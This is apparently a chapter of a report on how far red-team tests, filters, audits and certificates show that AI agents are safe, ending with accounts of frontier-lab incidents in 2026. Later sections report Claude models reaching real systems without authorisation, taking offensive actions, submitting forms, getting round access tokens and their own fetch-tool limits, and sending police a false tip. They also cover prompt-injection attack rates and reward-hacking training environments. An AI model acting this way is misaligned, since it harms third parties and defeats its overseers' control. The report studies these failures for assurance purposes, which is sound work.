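A red-team test supports conclusions only about the version of the system that the testers attacked. Suppose the retailer hires testers and gives them a demonstration version of its assistant that isn't connected to the customer database. They spend a week trying to make it say something offensive, and fail. The retailer can then truthfully tell customers that outside experts red-teamed its AI, although nobody tested what the assistant could do with the database password. In a more useful test, the retailer would connect the assistant to a copy of the database, using a password with the same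 permissions as the real one, and ask the testers to get the assistant to delete a record.

Mock tools, like those Cartagena and Teixeira used, can show what a model attempts, but not what damage it could do with a particular company's permissions. Their 17,420 usable runs cost about $120 in model fees, so cost is a weak reason for a company never to have checked whether its agent attempts forbidden actions, though staff time would add to it.

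Attack success rates can vary greatly with the choice of attacker. Anthropic reports how often planted instructions hijacked Fable 5.1 with the filters against such attacks turned off. In a fixed collection of attacks that had worked against other models, 0.1% succeeded on the first attempt. Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had trained on the test scenarios, succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on coding tasks, and a stronger version succeeded in 56.87%. With the filters on, the stronger version's rate fell to 12.80%, but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

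A salesperson could present any of these figures as the model's vulnerability to hijacking. The fixed collection probably understates the danger from a skilled attacker who adapts. Anthropic reasonably argues that the trained attacker overstates it, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they will attack or try 200 times unnoticed. Before comparing two products' scores, a buyer should ask who the attacker was and which protections were on.

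In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's filter that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. The US government responded with export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers little that was new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raised more false alarms in routine coding. A US government testing centre examined both the old and the new safeguards.

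A test reduces risk when people fix the flaw it finds and then check the fix. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a different one might still work. Eykholt and colleagues gave the makers of the two products they tested detailed information for repairs, but they report no retest of either. Their findings are therefore good evidence about those products in 2025 and weak evidence about them today.

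### One layer among several

Filter developers can answer much of this by pointing out that they never meant a filter to work alone. Anthropic calls its classifiers "one piece in a broader set of safeguards" that also includes access controls, safety training and later review of how people use the model. Security engineers call this defence in depth, where each layer can be imperfect because an attacker has to get past all of them.

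Filters also cover risks that permissions can't. The retailer's assistant needs permission to email customers, but that permission allows a message that reveals another customer's address as well as a helpful one. A filter might catch the harmful message. In the illustrative calculation, adding the filter to the permission limits prevented a further 0.54 harmful actions a year, which may well justify its cost.

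But the reply helps only an organization that has the other layers, and most of the large companies in the EMA survey hadn't limited their agents to the access they need. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning identified the user's attempt to manipulate it, but the model still tried to read four secret credentials. It wrote that it would "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". Access controls blocked the attempt in that run, but without them the same calls would have succeeded.

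Cartagena and Teixeira also compared runs of all six models with and without outside enforcement. The models attempted forbidden actions about equally often either way, though the study could have missed a difference of less than 10 to 13 percentage points. But enforcement reduced the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data appearing in the reply. The reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for the Chinese model GLM-4.7. One of the two researchers publishes the enforcement software they used, so they have some interest in the result, but the software is open source and anyone can repeat the test.

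Layers can also interfere with each other. In Gray Swan's original coding test, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter sent 95% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The planted instructions worked on 9.77% of the requests that the older model handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered. A filter against one kind of misuse seems to have made the coding agent easier to hijack. The size of the effect is unclear because the requests that got past the filter may have been easier ones, and the two models did equally well on the fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

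## What audits and certificates check

A customer who wants to know what the retailer's assistant can do with its database password usually can't hire testers to attack it. Customers therefore ask for an assurance certificate, a statement by an outside body or auditor that an organization meets a standard. AI suppliers commonly offer ISO/IEC 42001 certification or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's security controls. Both involve a check by an outsider, so they are better evidence than a policy the retailer wrote about itself, though how much better depends on what the outsider checked.

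### How an audit becomes a certificate

Suppose the retailer wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

1. The retailer decides which parts of its business and which AI systems the certificate will cover. It could include everything, or only the system that recommends products, which would leave the assistant out.
2. It chooses a certification body and pays it. An accreditation body supervises the certifier, but the retailer is the customer and can go to a competitor next time.
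3. Auditors read the retailer's documents, then interview staff and examine a sample of records to see whether people follow those documents.
4. The auditors list departures from the standard, and the retailer has to deal with the serious ones before it can pass.
5. The certifier issues a certificate that names the organization, the standard and the scope. It typically lasts three years, with a smaller audit every year, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

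Certifiers had no AI-specific rules at first, so they issued the earliest ISO/IEC 42001 certificates under general rules for auditing management systems. Some of those certificates are still valid. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001, in July 2025, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. IEC (2025), which co-published the standard, says the new requirements help show that certifiers are competent, consistent and reliable.

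Auditors have a conflict of interest when the companies they audit pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that measured how much harm this can do. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent teams sent by the researchers to measure again found that 59% did.

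For about half of the factories, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and later paid them extra for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers made these changes together, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the payment. AI certifiers also have accreditation to lose, so their error rate may be very different from that of Gujarat's auditors. But the retailer's arrangement has the same basic weakness as the one that failed there.

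Random sampling can also miss a single dangerous exception, even though it is good at detecting a process that often fails. Suppose the retailer has 400 accounts and credentials, and the auditors examine 25 at random. If 40 of the 400 have too much access, the auditors have about a 93% chance of finding at least one. If only the assistant's password has too much access, their chance of finding it is 25 in 400, or about 6%. A careful auditor would examine the most powerful accounts and credentials separately, but that helps only if the retailer's list shows that the assistant's password is one of them.

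### Whether anyone would examine an agent's permissions

An auditor could check whether the retailer follows a process for deciding what its agents may access, whether the database blocks a forbidden deletion, or whether fewer customers lose their data. A company can pass the first check and fail the other two. For example, if the head of IT has to approve every agent's access each quarter, and each time approves an agent's use of the password to the whole database, the company has followed its process even though the agent can still access everything in the database.

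ISO/IEC 42001 auditors mostly check process. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that a certificate shows an organization has a documented and audited way of identifying and treating AI risks, but not that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair. The certificate also doesn't give the organization a legal presumption that it complies with the EU's AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 isn't one of the Act's harmonised standards.

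Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026), in *CEDAR-42001*, show how much a finding of conformity can leave out. They broke the standard into 159 audit questions and answered them for an invented company that runs a fleet of autonomous vehicles. 89.9% of the answers conformed. They then scored each practice on whether the company could trace it, carried it out consistently, monitored it, improved it and coordinated it across the system. Only 34.3% of the conforming answers reached their "High-assurance" category, and other reasonable definitions of that category gave 22.4% to 46.2%. Since the company is fictional, these figures don't show how large the gap is at real companies. The extra scoring also relies on audit records, so it can't show whether an attacker could get in.

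Surve and colleagues also point out that industrial security supplements ISO/IEC 27001 with the IEC 62443 series, which covers the architecture and components of the control system. AI agents don't seem to have an established equivalent of IEC 62443 yet.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would therefore learn what the assistant's password gives access to only if the retailer had included the assistant in the scope, identified excess access as a risk and chosen a control for it, since the standard doesn't specifically require one. The auditor would then look for evidence that the retailer carries out the control, such as a signed review, but wouldn't normally log in with the password and try to delete a test record.

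SOC 2 reports assess a company's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion covers granting, changing and removing access with least privilege in mind. The company describes its system, states in writing that its controls meet the criteria, and hires an accounting firm to give an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, often six months or a year, and list their tests and any failures. A company can get a favourable opinion despite some listed failures, so a customer learns much more from the full report than from a badge on the company's website.

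A Type 2 audit can still miss an agent. Auditors often test access by comparing a list of accounts with a list of current staff and checking that a manager approved each person's role. If an engineer runs the help-desk agent under her own login, the auditors will see an administrator with the usual permissions and a manager's approval, but the agent won't be on their list. If the agent has its own account, a good auditor will probably ask who approved its access, but may have to take the company's word for how much access it needs.

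The company chooses which system the SOC 2 report covers, as it does for ISO/IEC 42001. A buyer who is shown either one could learn a lot by asking whether the scope included the agent's credentials and whether anyone tried to use them beyond their limits. Neither assessment measures whether the company's customers suffer less harm.

### What agent developers publish

For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined how developers document the safety of 30 widely used or otherwise prominent general-purpose AI agents. These were 12 chat applications with tools, five agents that operate browsers, phones or computers, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields of information, from the developer's legal identity to emergency stops. They used public information and corrections from developers, and didn't test the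 agents.

| What the public documents showed at the end of 2025 | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 42001 | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| Sandboxing, which confines the agent to an isolated environment | 9 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |

Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents, and found documented third-party tests for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Only four agents had a system card (a published safety report) that covered the agent and not just the model inside it. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard and 25 had no disclosed internal safety results, so at least 20 had a documented standard but no disclosed results.

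Business platforms published the least safety information, with 66% of their safety fields missing information, compared with 44% for chat applications. The researchers found that these platforms define safety mainly through compliance and data security rather than tests of the agent. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but didn't describe any sandboxing or containment.

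One of the platforms, HubSpot's Breeze, lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot documented a SOC 2 report and a penetration test by an outside firm, but published neither the test's method nor its results. The researchers also found no documented way to stop its agents. Breeze does limit agents through tool permissions and user roles, which is closer to managing authority than a text filter is. Approval is on by default, although agents that start automatically can run without it. Much also depends on the customer's setup, so an audit of HubSpot can't establish whether the retailer gave its own Breeze agent too much access.

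Developers may have safety measures that they haven't publicly documented. The researchers wrote "None found" where they saw no public information and kept "None" for confirmed absence. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. Some of the others may have thorough test results that they show to customers under a confidentiality agreement, or keep private to avoid helping attackers. A missing control may also be unnecessary, such as a sandbox for an agent that can only update a sales database. But the entries could overstate safety too, because nobody checked whether the documented controls work.

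The counts are therefore much better evidence about disclosure than about safety. Staufer and colleagues interpret them as a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which developers publish general frameworks but selectively disclose the evidence needed to assess the risk. That may be right, but customer demand could also explain the counts. Corporate buyers ask for SOC 2 by name, and it has a settled format, while few buyers know what to ask about sandboxing. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a documented compliance standard, compared with 24 of the other 25. Pressure from the same sort of customers could easily explain why nearly all of those 25 had one.

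### New York's compulsory audits

ISO/IEC 42001 certification and SOC 2 reports are voluntary. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires an independent auditor to check certain automated tools for bias every year if employers use them to decide whom to hire or promote. Employers must also post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool. The penalty can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

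The main measure is the impact ratio. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US federal agencies use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer that publishes the ratio can comply with the law even if its tool selects women at half the rate of men, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

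In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents a few months after the law took effect. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had posted both.

The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit broke the law. The law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, for example because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet this test. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, might think its tool falls outside the law, or might have an audit and be hiding it. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a situation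 Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

Some employers probably hide audits. In a companion study, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covers and then declined to post it. Withholding an unfavourable audit can be rational, because a rejected candidate could use it as evidence in court, and a discrimination case may cost far more than the city's fine. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below 0.8.

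Later audits were less flattering. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers evidently do publish some bad results. The larger problem was what the auditors had measured:

- Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool. A reader often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.
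- When there isn't enough real data, the law allows test data, which 16% of the reports used. In one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such an audit can't reveal anything about bias in the tool.
- In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditors left these people out of the ratios.

Missing data can greatly change an audit's result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and the ratio 0.6. If it selected them all, the rate would be 95 ÷ 150 = 0.63 and the ratio about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough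 information, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that this assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

Few of these problems required anyone to break the rules. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the law and its regulations largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

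The New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

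The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. Nobody has proved these violations, and some companies may account for several. The sample also favors compliant employers, because the department drew it from published lists of employers that had posted audits. It left out any employer that should have posted one and didn't.

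The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. The first point is weak because much of the evidence would have had to come through a hotline that lost three-quarters of the test calls. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one partly. It refused to look for violators that no one had complained about, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations. Timko and Schmidt's employer, DCI, sells these bias audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

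Enforcement may still tighten. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) told the law firm's clients that the department has a more aggressive commissioner and a bigger budget, and advised them to list their automated hiring tools. However, most of the initiatives it describes concern prices and subscriptions.

Connecticut has drawn on New York's law but left out the compulsory audit. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut must tell applicants and employees about such tools, and courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when someone sues for discrimination (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). In New York, publishing a bad test result mostly creates trouble for the employer. Connecticut's law could give employers a better reason to test honestly, because a serious test might help them in court.

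### Whether earlier certificates reduced harm

Nobody seems to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 reduces harm. The best comparison is probably ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that dates from 1996. It too requires procedures, objectives and reviews, and sets no limit on how much a factory may pollute. American law makes many factories report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could compare factories with and without the certificate.

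Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, compared more than 3,000 American facilities and found that those with a certified management process reduced their emissions more than the others. The result held after they adjusted for past emissions and for the decision to seek certification, since cleaner factories may be more likely to seek it. So certification of a management process can go with a real improvement, even when the standard doesn't require any improvement.

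Responsible Care did worse. The American chemical industry's trade association launched the programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies. At that time the programme didn't require outside audits, and the association didn't expel members that ignored its rules. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Potoski and Prakash similarly credit ISO 14001's outside audits, although those audits are private and the penalties for failing them are mild.

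Outside audits don't explain everything, however. In two 2013 studies of Responsible Care between 1988 and 2001, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants. But they also found that the programme prevented roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants. One possible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms other people. If AI certificates work in the same way, they will do more to stop the retailer's assistant from wiping the order database, which would halt sales, than to stop it from leaking customers' addresses.

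Companies with the same certificate also differ in how well they implement the standard. *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (Aravind and Christmann, 2011) found that facilities that implemented ISO 14001 well had better environmental results than certified facilities that implemented it poorly. *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006), a survey of Chinese companies certified to the quality-management standard ISO 9000, found that companies were more likely to use the standard in their daily work if their customers monitored them and might punish a failure. A customer who files the retailer's certificate without reading its scope gives the retailer little reason to do more than pass the audit.

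These findings apply only loosely to AI. Factory emissions are measured in kilograms, and the law requires companies to report them. No comparable public dataset covers the records that AI agents wrongly delete or the data they leak, so a study like Potoski and Prakash's would be very difficult for ISO/IEC 42001.

### Audit as ritual

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, gave the best-known critique of auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). Audits had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and many other organizations, with little evidence that they improved anything. Power argued that auditors can seldom judge the work itself, so they check the organization's own system for checking it. Organizations respond by producing the records that auditors need, and the process reassures everyone involved. When an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand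 more audits.

Much of this fits ISO/IEC 42001. Its auditors examine how a company manages its AI risks, using documents the company supplies. Power expected audits to affect organizations differently. Some keep the audit separate from their work, as Meyer and Rowan's theory of ceremonial inspection predicts. In others, people start choosing work that produces a good record, like the charity that built toilets to raise its count of beneficiaries. An AI team could similarly spend its time documenting low-risk chatbots because they are the easy ones.

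Defenders of auditing can argue that even a weak audit creates records and duties that someone can use later, and New York's experience supports them. Random scores and missing applicants became public only because employers had to post their audits. Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union collected those postings, and the city drew its list of 32 companies from their collection. The Comptroller's staff then used the same companies to show how little the city had found. As a result, the city promised changes, though nobody has yet shown that job applicants are better off.

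SOC 2 creates a duty more directly, because the company's managers must state in writing that their controls meet the criteria. If the retailer's managers state that they limit access to what each job requires, someone may finally check the assistant's password before the managers sign.

The value of the records also depends on who can read them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate contains little beyond the scope, and companies usually show a SOC 2 report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so outside researchers can't go through a hundred of them looking for agents that the auditors missed. New York's audits were often poor, but the public could read them, and public access may matter more than audit quality for exposing a bad practice.

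## What frontier labs promised and how they manage their own agents

Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, publish a lot about their safety measures, so outsiders can compare their promises with their conduct in some detail. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. Nobody could fine a company for breaking a commitment, and the White House created no system for monitoring compliance.

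### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, such as whether the company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 gave enough evidence that the answer was yes. The researchers ignored leaks and news reports.

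The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%, or four.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its filters, so a theft would undo much of the developer's other safety work. Three indicators covered this commitment: cybersecurity for the weights, detection of insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. Together the companies earned eight of a possible 48 points, an average of 17%. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight points between them, and the other 11 companies scored zero.

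A zero could mean that a company did nothing to protect its weights, didn't disclose what it did, or had nothing to protect. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may reasonably not want to reveal how it detects theft. Some of the 11 companies also had little to protect. Wang and colleagues note that the weight-security commitment is a poor fit for companies that mostly don't develop models. It also covers only unreleased weights, and Meta and Stability AI released the weights of their best-known models.

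The scores could also be too generous, because a company earned its point by describing a practice, whether or not its staff followed it. And they don't show what the promises changed, since a company may have already been testing its models before 2023. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies report what they did about each one.

Companies have disclosed more since the study's cut-off. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described strict access controls, penetration tests by its own staff and outsiders, and payments to people who report flaws in its training systems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights. Neither company gave numbers, so readers can't tell how large Anthropic's reduction was.

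The legal position has changed more. OpenAI now has a separate governance framework written for California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under SB 53, a large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own published framework, whereas breaking a promise to the White House carried no penalty.

### What the Summer 2026 index graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader and more recent assessment. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected public documents and answers to a company survey until 3 June 2026. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades.

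Anthropic got the highest overall grade and led five of the six domains. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. No company scored above a C− on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI powerful enough to threaten humanity.

The institute campaigns on this risk and is best known for a 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some of the seven reviewers are campaigners too, including the founders of the advocacy organizations Encode and Evitable. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. A different panel might well have graded all nine companies more leniently. The reviewers' specific complaints are more useful than the grades, because anyone can check them against the companies' documents.

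Critics say that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous capabilities. They also say that the companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds. For example, a company might promise extra safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to someone building a weapon, but two honest managers could disagree about whether the same test results showed significant help. A threshold such as "doubles the success rate of novices in this test" would leave less room for disagreement, although it might measure the wrong thing.

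The reviewers also couldn't establish who has the authority to stop a dangerous release. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt deployment without senior executives' agreement. At OpenAI, leadership can overrule the company's safety advisers. The institute was harshest about xAI, where no procedure linked a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so even a perfectly measured threshold would have no effect on practice.

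### Why the labs weakened their pause pledges

Pledges to pause development used to be a standard part of labs' safety frameworks. Labs generally promised to stop if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a 2025 comparison by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements their policies share.

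The frameworks did influence practice. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model's abilities required them. These included security measures to make the model's weights harder to steal and filters meant to stop it from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

In early 2026 Anthropic replaced that version of its framework with Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, which weakened the commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others kept training and releasing models without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe. The policy still commits the company to substantial disclosure, including a risk report every three to six months, and the Future of Life Institute praised its commitments to outside audits. But a company can meet its disclosure commitments and keep training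 even when its risk reports are alarming.

OpenAI made a similar argument when it revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Under the framework, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The leaders who make these decisions are also responsible for the company's revenue and its position against rivals.

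The argument about rivals is coherent, because a careful lab that stops for a year might only lose its customers and researchers to a careless one. But if four labs each promise to stop if the other three do, all four can keep their promises while none stops. The condition is also hard for outsiders to check, because they can't judge whether a rival's safeguards are "comparable" without knowing what they are.

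Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes slowing the company's own work, which it can do alone, from slowing the whole field, which needs governments and a way to verify that everyone complies. The company supports adopting such a mechanism as soon as possible. But coordinating a slowdown carries legal risks. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, which OpenAI's chief executive backed, has already helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit.

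A weaker pledge can also reduce policy-practice decoupling without making anyone safer. If a lab promises to pause but would not do so, it can close the gap by keeping the promise or by withdrawing it. SB 53's penalties may have made withdrawal more attractive. The institute noticed that several labs updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that timing is only suggestive, and OpenAI added its clause about rivals before California had passed the law. Regulators do at least know not to rely on a promise that is openly weak.

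The remaining thresholds still matter. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for any model that reaches a "Critical" level of capability. On 7 August 2026 the company determined that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. It then required monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and kept much of the work on Astra paused until that work met a stricter security standard. A serious incident the month before had also pushed OpenAI toward such restrictions, so the threshold was not the only cause.

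### Work the labs stopped in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew internal access to a model it had trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model had failed in new ways that pre-release tests hadn't caught. OpenAI used those failures to build new tests. Both labs stopped larger pieces of work that year.

| When | Lab | What it stopped | For how long |
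|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Changes to the environments in which it trains models | About a month |
| August | Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and riskier training | Several weeks for training, with some still paused on 31 August |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run held for longer |
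| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| October | Anthropic | Live internet access in all internal evaluations | Until it is confident that it can control its agents |

Reinforcement learning is training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Models often practise with real tools, so a model in training can be an agent with access to computers months before any customer uses it. The early frameworks concentrated on what a model could do after release, but the incidents in 2026 mostly happened during training and testing.

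### Anthropic's tests reach real systems

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. An outside company was testing how well the models could hack, so they ran without their usual cybersecurity filters. The test environment was supposed to keep them within their authority by having no internet connection, but someone had configured it wrongly and left the connection open.

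The instructions made things worse by telling the models they had no internet access. A model that then reached a real website had some reason to treat it as part of the exercise. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real site.

But confusion doesn't explain everything. In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. In some of the incidents, the models had tried to stop the task. Anthropic says the causes include the faulty set-up and the models' readiness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

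In April the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, paused most new features and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its old job. It also blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and reduced standing access. By its own account, this effort missed evaluations, especially those by outside companies. The retailer could make the same mistake if it locked down all its own accounts but overlooked the contractor who tests its assistant.

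Anthropic had been relying on one layer of protection and has now added several:

- A filter looks for attempts to escape a test environment or use an unexpected internet connection. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.
- Outside testers must by default use an isolated environment with no internet access, keep the keys to the model outside it, and check the configuration before every evaluation.
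- Before a series of tests, the testers should ask the model to try to break out, ideally inside a second isolated environment, and to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Instructions must set a rule ("You should not access the internet") instead of making a claim that may be false ("You do not have internet access").

The last change is easy to make and fixes a real problem, but it still depends on the model following the rule, so the isolation matters more. Anthropic asked partners to commit to these practices if they test unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity filters, and it says it follows them internally.

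Human approval can weaken an automated check. Before the incidents, Anthropic screened its training environments for flaws that rewarded cheating, because it had found that training on such flaws makes models more willing to take harmful actions. Its automated monitors correctly flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use. During the April freeze, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and reinstated them only after repairs. It is now making flags harder to dismiss.

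Outside scrutiny has already improved the record of these incidents. While preparing files for an independent review that METR planned, Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first scan had missed. It also published a transcript for others to analyse. The UK institute had made its own report. The public still depends on Anthropic for most details, but the incidents have had considerably more checking than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would normally do.

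### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers less dramatic cases, some involving websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic puts them in four groups, in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own web-fetching tool.

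Most of these cases involved an existing limit. The last one is the most instructive for other companies because the limit was in Anthropic's own tool. Claude got around it with an ordinary URL shortener. IBM's testers had found a similar weakness in a list of permitted commands. Both limits applied to what the agent asked for but left a way around them.

An agent that can open a website can often also submit its forms. For example, the assistant that booked gym classes could change other people's bookings. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, and that Anthropic found these problems in a review that began in July. According to Сизов, the company still considers its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, insufficient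 for skills such as web search and computer use.

Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents. This limits what an agent can reach and is enforced from outside the model, so it doesn't depend on the training that Anthropic found inadequate. None of the AI laws and standards compared earlier specifically requires such a limit. However, tests without internet access reveal less about how an agent will behave on the internet, where customers use it.

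The suspension covers only evaluations, but some of the incidents came from internal use, so it addresses only part of the problem. Anthropic called the real-world impact minimal. It briefed the White House and notified every agency involved, and those agencies can check its account against their own server logs. Others can't easily check it because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

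### OpenAI's shutdown that didn't work

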